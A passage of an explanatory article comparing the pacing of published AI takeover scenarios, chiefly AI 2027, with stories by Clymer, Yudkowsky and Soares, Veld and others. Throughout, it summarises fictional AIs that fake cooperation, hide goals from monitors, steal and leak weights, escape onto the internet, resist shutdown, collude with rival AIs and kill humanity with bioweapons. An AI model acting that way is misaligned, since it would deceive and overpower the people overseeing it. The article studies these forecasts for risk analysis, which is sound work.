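# The pacing of AI takeover forecasts: AI 2027 and other stories of losing control within a few years

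## What these forecast stories are and how their pace is measured

A scenario forecast is a dated, concrete story about one possible future, written so that readers can later check it against events. Since early 2025, several researchers have published scenario forecasts in which humans lose control of AI within a few years, meaning that they can no longer stop or correct the systems they run. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kill almost everyone in 2030. Its central claim is that once AI does most of the research that improves AI, steps that used to take years take months.

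These stories date back to August 2021, when Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI from 2022 to 2026 that ends before any takeover. In early 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, which runs from the first computer-using models to a superintelligence that secretly controls its makers' infrastructure. In April 2025, a team that Kokotajlo had set up after leaving OpenAI published *AI 2027*, which continued his earlier story to superintelligence and beyond.

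Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 story in chronological order, drafting a history of 2022, then assuming it had happened and writing 2023 on that basis, and so on. He argued that most authors start from an ending and arrange events to reach it. That habit is especially bad for pace, since an author who needs a catastrophe by the end has a reason to speed up events. Kokotajlo also wanted dates, durations and numbers, which he found lacking in earlier stories of AI doom by the researcher Paul Christiano.

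*AI 2027* used much the same method. Its team wrote one period, then the next, until they reached an ending, and then scrapped the result and did it again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments as advanced AI is developed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview of August 2026, co-author Eli Lifland dated the first draft to early 2024. He wrote most of that draft, Kokotajlo supplied much of the overall narrative, Thomas Larsen joined in about mid-2024, and Romeo Dean worked on computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging.

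The website also carries research supplements with simulations, but the story's dates mostly did not come from them. Lifland told AXRP that the team made its forecasts of timelines and takeoff rather late, when moving the story by a year or doubling the length of its fast phase would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast helped to space the milestones relative to one another, but otherwise the two forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. The year 2027 was originally based on the judgment of one experienced forecaster, Kokotajlo, whose median was close to that year when the writing began. An error in the simulations would therefore weaken the case for the date without removing that basis.

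Each added detail also makes the whole story less likely to come true. Lifland readily conceded that many of the details were improbable, and he recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AIs acquire. Choosing the most likely outcome at every point would not solve this, because the story would then be much calmer than the future usually is. In his example, an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome never includes it, although the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. AI 2027 instead aimed to get the large features right (the timing, the misalignment of the AIs, the involvement of government) and to fill in the rest plausibly.

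### Four quantities that readers confuse

The pace of a takeover story involves a start date, the length of each interval after it, a point of no return and a first visible catastrophe. People often argue about one of these while citing evidence about another.

In *AI 2027* the start date is March 2027, when the fictional leading company, OpenBrain, has an AI that can do all its coding. The intervals that follow are five months, three months and one month, ending in superintelligence in December 2027. Forecasters use "timelines" for the calendar date on which a capability arrives, and "takeoff" for the interval between automated coding or research and superintelligence. If the automated coder arrived in March 2030 and superintelligence in December 2030, *AI 2027* would have been three years wrong about timelines but exactly right about takeoff. It could equally be right about when coding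 is automated but wrong about takeoff, if superintelligence took another decade to arrive.

Kokotajlo's 2021 story is a milder case of predicting the right event on the wrong date. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post announcing the new scenario, Kokotajlo predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China for mid-2024 and AI mastery of the board game Diplomacy for 2025. Both happened earlier, in late 2022. Alexander was a collaborator and warmly admired the 2021 story, so his general verdict on it should carry somewhat less weight, but these two misses are specific.

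The point of no return is the moment after which humans could not regain control, and it may not be visible from outside. The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge in autumn 2027, over whether to keep racing with a model that shows signs of working against its makers. On one reading, the decision to keep racing is the point of no return. In that ending the mass killing comes in 2030, more than two years later, so anyone watching only for the catastrophe would notice too late. Lifland explained the gap to AXRP by saying that the AIs are in no rush and wait until they could survive without people, while humans go on formally approving decisions they no longer control.

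Even the forecasters' own records mix up some of these quantities. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's past medians for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all cognitive work. The entry for November 2020 is based on his remark that there was about a 50% chance of the point of no return by 2030, which is a different event from the arrival of AGI, though the two could happen close together.

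### The milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the supplements, defines four events because "AGI" is too vague a term for measuring intervals.

A superhuman coder (SC) does the coding part of AI research, which includes implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run. The company must be able to run thirty times as many copies as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing budget, and each copy must finish coding tasks on average thirty times faster than the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same conditions on number of copies and speed for the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing experiments.

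A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is an AI whose research skill is two gaps above that of a company's best researcher, where one gap is the difference between the company's median researcher and its best. The gaps are ratios, so they multiply. If the best researcher is worth three median ones, a SIAR's skill is worth nine times the best researcher's, before counting its speed and its copies. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is, roughly, AI that is two such gaps above the best human professional at every cognitive task, with the gap measured across each whole field rather than within one company.

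The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the original simulations that December, predicts when a fifth milestone, the automated coder (AC), will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Unlike the definition of a superhuman coder (SC), this one doesn't require a thirtyfold speed or a set number of copies. A company could plausibly reach AC before SC, so a forecast for AC and an older forecast for SC predict different events.

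The table shows when the four original milestones occur in the story, beside the dates Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast, assuming SC arrives in March 2027. The last column gives their estimate of the progress multiplier at each milestone.

| Milestone | Date in *AI 2027* | Forecast median (80% interval) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 |
| SAR | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 |
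| SIAR | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 |
| ASI | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 |

### The progress multiplier

The progress multiplier is the number of weeks a company would need without AI to match the algorithmic progress it makes in one week with AI. In the story, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, so a week of work with AI produces as much progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier includes time spent waiting for experiments, so it is lower if experiments take days to run and AI cannot shorten them.

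The multiplier covers only algorithms, meaning better ways of turning computing power into capable AI. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of current AI progress to algorithms and half to more computing power, which the multiplier doesn't apply to. So when OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 10, total progress is only about five times faster than normal. A multiplier of 1.5 speeds up total progress by about a quarter.

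The multiplier also measures speed relative to human researchers, and rapid progress may not last. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality has been halving every year under human researchers. At a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have hit hard limits after five to ten years, the AIs would hit the same limits after roughly 18 to 36 days, and the cost would level off. A large multiplier uses up the available improvements sooner, but it does not measure how many remain.

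The baseline is a company forbidden to use any AI from after 2024 to speed up its algorithmic research. No company restricts itself this way just to measure the difference, so published multipliers are estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland based theirs on small surveys of researchers and their own reasoning about bottlenecks, and they call the value of 5 for a superhuman coder a guess.

### The most likely year and the median year

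*AI 2027* is set in its authors' most likely year, the mode of their forecasts. The median is the date by which they give an even chance that the event has happened. The two separate whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates, as in this invented example for the arrival of some milestone:

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by year's end |
|---|---|---|
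| 2026 | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 16% | 20% |
| 2028 | 14% | 34% |
| 2029 | 10% | 44% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% |
| Later or never | 48%, thinly spread | |

The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, and the median is 2030. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly write a story set in 2027 while thinking there is an 80% chance that the event happens later or never. The lead of 2027 over 2028 is also too small to matter much.

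While the team was writing AI 2027, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (the phase in which AIs do AI research that makes them better at it) moved from 2027 to 2028. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median at publication was 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI. Alexander suggested reading AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that AI would progress at least as fast in about a fifth of possible futures.

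Many readers missed this distinction. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared its old mode with newer medians or with a model run on median settings. In the invented example, that comparison would show a three-year delay even if nobody had changed their forecast. Kokotajlo had changed his, but by less than the headlines implied. The project also admitted that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently. The year in the title *AI 2027* added to the confusion.

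A subtler version of the problem affects the intervals. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median time from SC to SAR at 0.3 years, from SAR to SIAR at another 0.3, and from SIAR to ASI at 0.16. These add up to about nine months, which is how long the story takes, but their median for all three steps together is thirteen months. The totals differ because a step can be at most a few months faster than its median but can take decades longer, and any of the three steps could be delayed. A story in which each step takes its median time is therefore faster than the median forecast for the whole sequence. The match between the story's length and the sum of the medians may be partly accidental, as the authors kept adjusting their forecasts after they had fixed the story's dates.

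### Five times faster or slower

In AI 2027, the AIs go from mostly doing the job of a research engineer to surpassing all humans at all tasks over the course of 2027. The AI Futures Project calls this pace roughly its median guess and thinks it plausible that the same change could happen up to about five times faster or slower. That gives a range of about ten weeks to five years. A process that began in January 2027 would end in mid-March 2027 in the fast case and in December 2031 in the slow one.

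Five years would give anyone hoping to intervene at least one American presidential election and time to pass laws and test them, while ten weeks would barely cover a round of hearings. The pace could also fall outside this fivefold range. In the takeoff forecast, the 80% interval for superintelligence runs from three months after the superhuman coder arrives to some time after 2100. That simulation holds training compute fixed, though, and growth in compute would presumably bring some of the latest dates forward.

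## The calendar of AI 2027, month by month

*AI 2027* begins in mid-2025 with five chapters that each cover a third or half of a year. From January 2027, each chapter covers one month, until the story splits into two endings in October. The race ending continues month by month to December, then year by year. In the table, a dash means the AI Futures Project gives no multiplier for the date, and the last two rows follow the race ending.

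| Date | Model | Multiplier | Main event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Early agents | – | Companies sell agents that can use a computer but often fail |
| Late 2025 | Agent-1, internal | – | OpenBrain trains a model that is especially good at AI research |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | OpenBrain speeds up its own research and releases the model |
| Mid-2026 | Agent-1 | – | China begins to merge its AI companies into one project |
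| Late 2026 | Agent-1-mini | – | A model ten times cheaper upsets the market for junior programmers |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | OpenBrain keeps its new model inside the company |
| February 2027 | Agent-2 | – | China steals the model |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Superhuman coder (SC) |
| April 2027 | Agent-3 | – | Safety tests cannot tell honesty from better lying |
| May 2027 | Agent-3 | – | The White House expects AGI soon and tightens security |
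| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add |
| July 2027 | Agent-3-mini | – | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases a cheaper model |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR); Washington prepares for an arms race |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50 | Monitors find signs that the model is working against the company |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 | – | The warning leaks, and a committee votes on whether to continue |
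| November 2027 | Agent-5 | – | Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 | – | Artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

Two entries don't quite match the rest of the project's material. Its list of milestones puts the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in August, but Agent-4, which it identifies as the SAR, appears only in the September chapter. The March multiplier of 4 is also slightly below the 5 that the takeoff forecast assigns to a superhuman coder.

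AI 2027 gives its most precise dates for the period its authors are least sure about. The AI Futures Project considers its forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because up to that point it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the forecast assumes that these trends speed up because AI is doing the research, an effect the project says is much harder to predict. The individual months are therefore best read as an illustration of the pace the authors had in mind.

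### How quickly the pace rises

The multiplier takes about a year to double from 1.5 to 3. Later it goes from 4 to 10 in three months, from 10 to 25 in two, and from 25 to 50 in one. If each value holds until the next one, the first nine months of 2027 bring as much algorithmic progress as human researchers would make in about 113 months, or nearly nine and a half years. Two thirds of that progress comes in August and September.

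Much of the story's speed therefore depends on what happens after July. If the multiplier stayed at 10 from then on, OpenBrain would have made just under five years of progress by the end of September, about half as much as in the story. That would still be very fast, but Agent-4 would probably not arrive on time.

The intervals between new models in AI 2027 do not shrink steadily. Agent-2 comes about a year after Agent-1, Agent-3 two months after Agent-2, Agent-4 six months later and Agent-5 two months after that. Agent-3 keeps improving during the six-month gap. By June a shortage of computing power is slowing OpenBrain's progress, so the company gives its existing model almost continuous extra training instead of starting giant new training runs.

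### Each model helps to build the next

AI 2027 moves quickly mainly because each model helps build its successor. OpenBrain trains Agent-1 with AI research in mind, then uses it to prepare training data for Agent-2. By January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but it only matches a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at judging which experiments are worth running.

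In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help the company make two breakthroughs. One lets a model reason in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that it passes back to itself, whereas earlier models had to write their thoughts down as text. A written token, roughly a word or part of one, carries about 17 bits of information, and neuralese could carry more than a thousand times as much. The other breakthrough is iterated distillation and amplification. The company uses a lot of computing power to get a better answer than the model would normally give, trains the model to produce the same answer with less computing power, and repeats the process with the improved model.

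These breakthroughs produce Agent-3, which takes over the coding. OpenBrain can now quickly build training exercises for the skills that Agent-3 still lacks, including research judgment. Agent-3's research then leads to Agent-4, which learns far more efficiently and takes about three weeks to train. In the race ending, Agent-4 creates Agent-5 by working out how its own network functions and rewriting much of it as readable code.

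The pace of AI 2027 may hold up without neuralese, though the March breakthroughs look vulnerable because they have to arrive in a particular month. At publication, the AI Futures Project knew of no leading company that used neuralese in its best models, and guessed that the gains were still too small to justify the less efficient training. It expected the trade-off to look much better by April 2027. It also named substitutes, such as artificial languages that are more efficient than English but hard for people to read. The danger depends more than the pace does on neuralese or some substitute because, according to the AI Futures Project, people would notice misalignment (goals other than the intended ones) much more easily if the AIs still reasoned in mostly honest English.

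### The theft and the two-month lag

The theft in February adds to the pace without giving OpenBrain any new ability, because it brings a Chinese rival close enough to make a pause look dangerous.

In mid-2026 the rival, a fictional company called DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese spies then copy Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They take about 4% of the file from each of 25 servers and finish in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little immediate damage because China has moved 40% of its AI computing power to a single well-defended site. By August DeepCent is only two months behind, although its multiplier is 10, compared with OpenBrain's 25.

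In September OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The argument against this, both then and in October, is that DeepCent would take the lead. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts rebuilding in October and by January 2028 has a safe model about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, which suggests that stopping would set the company back about three months. With a six-month lead, OpenBrain could easily have accepted that delay and stayed ahead.

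A two-month lead leaves less room for a pause, but it doesn't clearly rule one out. In August DeepCent is moving at half OpenBrain's pace. At that rate it would need about four months to cover what OpenBrain covered in two, slightly longer than the rebuilding takes. AI 2027 nevertheless has the two companies level by December. DeepCent could plausibly speed up as its models improve, but the story's case against a pause depends on this happening quickly.

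It's also unclear that a longer lead would have changed anyone's mind. In November of the race ending, DeepCent has fallen three months behind and China offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" The arms race thus keeps OpenBrain going both in September, when its lead is too small to allow a pause, and in November, when the lead has grown.

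Alexander explained the logic behind this in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), a list of personal opinions. He compared superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly. Whoever gets it first has a strong incentive to use it at once, and whoever is about to come second has a strong incentive to prevent that. If America were three months ahead, China might consider attacking American datacenters. Alexander thought the same situation could also lead to a deal. In the story, China seeks an arms control treaty in August and again in November. China is behind and wants everyone to slow down, but the pace holds because Washington refuses.

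After superintelligence arrives, rivalry also speeds up the building of factories. Alexander argued that if full automation meant economic growth of 50% a year and half-hearted automation meant 25%, a country could not risk delaying for more than a year or so. If two economies started at the same size and grew at those rates, the faster one would be about 1.7 times as large after three years, which would matter a great deal in an arms race. But this gap takes years to build up, so it gives a country less reason to refuse a pause of a few months.

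Most of the other events in the calendar are consequences of the speed of AI progress. The scenario could omit the protests, the turmoil among junior programmers and the release of Agent-3-mini without changing the date of any milestone. Alexander noted another consequence in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Open-source models trail the leaders by a year or two, which is about as long as the intelligence explosion takes. When the leading AIs pass human level, the open ones are therefore only somewhat better than the best models of 2025 and cannot act as a check on the leading ones.

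### The race ending

In October 2027, a joint committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November and soon gives it more autonomy. By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult it directly.

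AI 2027 calls that December "probably the last month" in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The economy is booming, politics has become friendlier, and no visible event marks the change. Agent-5 could perhaps attempt a coup already, but people could probably still switch it off, so it works through existing institutions.

By mid-2028 OpenBrain has judged Agent-5 safe and released it to the public. The United States and China set up special economic zones, where AIs plan the factories and most regulation does not apply. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries, now heavily armed, agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1. The treaty is a sham, because the two AIs have used it to strike their own bargain, and Consensus-1 serves them both.

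By early 2030, factories and robots have filled the zones and spread across large parts of the ocean. For about three months, Consensus-1 builds around the areas where people live. In mid-2030, it infects almost everyone with biological weapons, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours.

Humans lose control about nine months after the superhuman coder arrives, and the open violence begins about two and a half years after that. The two phases depend on different assumptions. The pace during 2027 depends on research inside datacenters, while the pace from 2028 depends mainly on how fast AIs can build factories and robots. If that construction took five times as long, and Agent-5 kept its hold on governments throughout, the killing would move from 2030 to about 2040, but the last month of plausible human control would still be December 2027. Evidence that factories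 take a long time to build is therefore a good reason to doubt the date of extinction, but a much weaker reason to doubt when humans lose control.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, so the copies have to message each other in English. Several dozen outside researchers join the safety team, which makes it about five times as strong. The team questions isolated copies about their earlier research and gets contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

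Before the end of October the company has also trained a replacement, Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. It is still misaligned, but it can't plot without its overseers noticing. Safer-1 multiplies the pace of research by 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies. OpenBrain buys most of their computing power, raising its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. By December DeepCent's AI has caught up with OpenBrain's in quality, but DeepCent has only a fifth as much computing power. Both governments consider a treaty but take no action.

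In January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is readable and aligned, meaning it has the goals its makers intended. Safer-3 follows in February with a multiplier of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's model. In April Safer-3 designs Safer-4, which is superintelligent and arrives only four months later than superintelligence would have without the slowdown.

| Event | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
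|---|---|---|
| Committee's 6–4 vote | October 2027, to continue | October 2027, to slow down |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Public release of a superhuman AI | Mid-2028 | May 2028 |
| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | Projected for mid-2028 |
| US–China treaty | 2029 | July 2028 |
| Outcome | Human extinction in mid-2030 | A bloodless coup in China around 2030, then a US-led world government |

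Superintelligence arrives thirteen months after the superhuman coder in the slowdown ending, compared with nine in the race ending. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast for the whole sequence was thirteen months.

Outside the datacenters, events move faster in the slowdown ending than in the race ending. The special economic zones are running by May 2028, robot production is due to reach a million a month by the middle of the year, and the treaty comes in July. That treaty also involves a secret bargain between the AIs, but Safer-4 reports it accurately to the White House. The world then has months to replace its chips with ones that can only run AIs bound by the treaty. By the American election in November, the arms buildup has slowed.

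The alignment work is the least convincing part of this schedule. Hundreds of researchers join the project in December, and after about a month they have a training method that gives an AI the right goals. AI 2027 explains the speed by having AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding. The AI Futures Project says that the ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and it does not recommend this course. Even in this ending, the human researchers can't keep up with Safer-4 by April, and some of them beg for more time. OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

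### A century in six months

The race ending of AI 2027 also measures time by how fast Agent-5 thinks. It says that by mid-2028, "a century has passed within the Agent-5 collective" in the previous six months. AI 2027 assumes that Agent-5 reads, writes and thinks 200 times as fast as a human on average, so half a year gives it 200 × 0.5 = 100 years of human thinking time.

In AI 2027, Agent-4 runs at 50 times human speed, so each calendar week is equivalent to about a year for its collective. In October it runs at 60 times human speed, which makes two months equivalent to a decade.

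Subjective time measures how long the AIs have to think, not how much progress they make. In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at 50 times human speed, so together they do as much thinking as 15 million people. Yet research goes only about 50 times faster than normal, because the copies have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. A subjective century therefore yields much less than a century of scientific progress. AI 2027 also notes that in mid-2028 Agent-5 still has only a few months of real-world experience in most professions.

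At 200 times human speed, the AIs experience almost four years between two weekly meetings, which leaves little room for human oversight. AI 2027 imagines institutions and ideologies rising and falling inside the collective in such intervals, and suggests that even two months could be enough for ideas to spread and change among Agent-4's copies. An overseer who checked the AIs' goals at one meeting might find quite different ones at the next.

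The figure of 200 is a supposition, and it depends partly on how a company uses its hardware. The company can run more copies slowly or fewer copies fast, a trade-off that the AI Futures Project plots in a chart on its website. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain runs almost a million copies of its best AI, Safer-4, which is also superintelligent, at 40 times human speed. At that speed, six months would contain twenty years of thinking time instead of a hundred.

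## How the pace differs between published takeover stories

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, humans lose control long before the killing starts. Other authors put similar events in a different order and space them very differently.

Four of their stories are detailed enough to compare. Clymer's runs for two years from early 2025. The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), follows an AI called Sable from one night in a datacenter to the end of life on Earth. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) reruns AI 2027 with two assumptions changed. *Take-off*, one of five scenarios in *The future of AI* by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes an intelligence explosion with two possible endings.

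| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Clymer | Sable | Veld | *Take-off*, "Loss of control" ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Mid-2025 | Early 2025 | A night in the near future | January 2027 | Mid-2025 |
| Trigger of acceleration | Superhuman coder, March 2027 | AI writes nearly all its maker's code, October 2025 | A 16-hour test run | Superhuman AI researcher, September 2027 | Coding agents, February 2026 |
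| First covert act by the AI | By September 2027 | Before June 2026 | First night | September 2027 | Suspected in September 2027 |
| Point of no return | December 2027 | Before June 2026 | Within weeks | November 2027 | Around 2030 |
| First visible catastrophe | Mid-2030, mass killing | June 2026, pathogens in 30 cities | After about half a year, a plague | December 2027, drone strike on a datacenter | Early 2032, assassinations |
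| End | Mid-2030, extinction | End of 2026, AI has won | Superintelligence after three years, then extinction | End of 2028, a treaty AI runs on most AI chips | Mid-2032, a merged AI takes over |

Only AI 2027 comes close to giving a date for its point of no return. The other entries in that row are inferences from the plots, and a reader could reasonably place some of them months or more earlier or later.

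The stories differ less in the pace of research than in the pace of what follows. Superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder in AI 2027, within about eight months of the equivalent point in Clymer's story, and about half a year after research is almost fully automatic in Take-off. Catastrophe comes at most a few months after superintelligence in Clymer's story, but two and a half years after it in AI 2027 and three years after it in Take-off. In Sable's story, the catastrophe comes before superintelligence. Most of the spread therefore comes from different assumptions about the AI's situation once it can act.

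### Striking before the robots exist

In Clymer's story, a company called OpenEye trains a model called U3 in the first half of 2025, using a loop in which the model's own work improves it. By October, U3 writes almost all of OpenEye's code, according to the chronology in Ånestrand's *What if Agent-4 breaks out* (2025), a comparison of several takeover stories. Some people worry that they can't follow U3's internal reasoning, but commercial and international competition outweighs their concerns.

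Meanwhile, U3 develops its own goals but pretends to cooperate. Once it is superintelligent, it secretly takes control of OpenEye's infrastructure and sabotages the safety measures. It gives a copy of itself to spies and escapes onto the internet from an insecure cloud server, and nobody notices. U3 keeps improving inside OpenEye, which saves a lot of time because the escaped copies don't have to find enough computing power to improve themselves.

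U3 then develops bioweapons in simulation, including a mold built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. It gets human scientists to run the tests by making them think they are working on a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between the United States and China, which stops short of the full nuclear exchange U3 sought. In June 2026 it releases pathogens in 30 major cities. It defeats the remaining resistance by the end of the year and eventually confines the few survivors to managed environments.

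U3 can complete the last stage in six months because it uses human helpers in place of a robot economy. Before the attack, it finds and vaccinates criminal groups and cults that it can easily manipulate, and they help it set up industrial bases. It only has to rebuild industry faster than the human survivors do, and it offers vaccines and resistant crops to those who surrender. Consensus-1, the jointly designed AI in AI 2027, waits to attack until factories and robots cover much of the planet. U3's plan is much quicker but has more ways to fail, since it relies on criminal groups and cults to help run industry during a pandemic.

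Ånestrand suggested that the AIs in AI 2027 could have moved this quickly too. The scenario rates robotics at 2.1 in October 2027, just above the best human level, and he thought the world's capacity to make robots was probably good enough by then. However, the rating measures the robots' skill rather than their number. In AI 2027, production doesn't reach a million robots a month until the end of 2028, so an attack in late 2027 would have had to depend on human helpers, as U3's does.

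Sable also strikes before it has robots. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the company Galvanic runs Sable for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, to test it on hard mathematical problems. After one hour, its thinking has changed so much that the monitoring systems no longer reliably recognize thoughts about escape. Sable repeats certain thoughts while it solves the problems, so that the next round of training will build them into every later copy. Galvanic releases it to corporate customers a few days later.

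The copies steal Sable's weights and obtain 2,000 GPUs that nobody monitors. Sable then breaks into Galvanic and replaces the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, just before its public release. The story then slows down, with Sable spending two months gathering money and human helpers. After another three months, its main concern is rival AI projects. It can sabotage many of them, but it can't reach some military labs because their networks have no outside connection.

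To get its robots built, Sable releases a virus that gives people twelve kinds of cancer about a month after a mild infection. Designing a cure for each patient takes every GPU in the world, all running Sable-mini. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. Factories then build humanoid robots to replace people as they die. In AI 2027, by contrast, the AIs build their robots before they kill people.

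Sable begins its takeover before it is superintelligent. It becomes superintelligent three years after it leaves the lab, about two and a half years after the plague begins. In AI 2027, superintelligence comes before the biological attack.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the middle of the story slow on purpose. They explain on the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped from the first night to superintelligence. They considered this entirely plausible but thought readers would find it less believable. The three years are therefore poor evidence of how long they think a takeover would take.

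### When rivals make waiting costly

In Veld's story, open violence begins only about three months after Agent-4 arrives, in large part because of rival AIs. OpenBrain dominates the American race in AI 2027, but Veld gives it only a one-month lead over two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. In the other main change, Agent-4 resists its shutdown. Veld kept AI 2027's calendar to make the effects of these two changes easier to see.

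Competition brings strong models to market sooner. In May and June 2027 the companies release agents that can automate a large share of software engineering and other remote work, and unemployment jumps. A NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from a hospital network's medication software, and four patients die. The accident is not part of any takeover, but because of it the public and the government are already alarmed when Agent-4 appears in September.

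Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its real goals. Because it does much of the company's security work, it can let the next Chinese theft attempt succeed, and it does. In early October it forms an alliance with DeepCent's model, later renamed Deep-2. After a whistleblower leaks OpenBrain's internal warning, the US government has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other for a week. The President then orders Agent-4 shut down. China also freezes its copies of Agent-4, but by then Agent-4 has sent its weights to crypto-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world.

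On November 5, Agent-4 publishes its weights and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. More than a dozen governments start using it for low-stakes tasks. By the end of the month, many of them have put it in charge of targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles.

Even so, the two AIs estimate only a 10% chance of a successful takeover. Waiting would bring them more resources, but they would soon fall behind Elara-3. The United States has far more computing power and is using over 300,000 automated researchers to improve it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 therefore decide to act now rather than wait. On December 4 an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacenter in the United Arab Emirates. The United States retaliates but doesn't escalate further, and the AIs offer a settlement. By the end of the year the main powers have signed an arms control treaty. A secret agreement gives Deep-2 half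 of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 and the human side the rest.

Kokotajlo, whose comments follow the story, found this "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He still took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in his team's tabletop exercises. Those exercises are fairly weak support, since a player can commit a whole government in minutes. The hardest part to believe is that many governments would hand weapons to an unfamiliar AI within a month of its first message. Kokotajlo accepted one criticism of his own AI 2027, that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the slowdown ending.

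Veld found it hard to say whether the deal would hold or collapse into a world war, and he chose the ending in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out. Once the treaty begins, the pace depends on how fast chips can be made. The AIs need nearly a year to produce enough chips that can run only the treaty's enforcer, and in the meantime governments switch off roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power.

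Escapes by weaker AIs make less difference to the schedule. Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) diverges from AI 2027 in mid-2026, when a developer releases the weights of a model that can copy itself across cloud services. By November 2026 about 100,000 such AIs are running, of which 70% aim to earn money and 3% aim to cause destruction. By spring 2027 there are about a million. Research at the leading companies still roughly follows AI 2027's schedule, because the escaped AIs lack the computing power to improve themselves much.

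The larger effect is on politics, where constant crises push Washington and Beijing into real cooperation. The story ends with two blocs sharing the solar system under a treaty. Ånestrand's own polling figures make this turn look a little sudden. Although the story has a million rogue AIs, only 8% of Americans in April 2027 consider AI the country's most pressing problem, compared with 5% in AI 2027.

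In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms expected slightly slower progress than AI 2027 describes, mostly because companies would hit more bottlenecks. He also expected more rogue agents and worse information security.

### Living beside superintelligence

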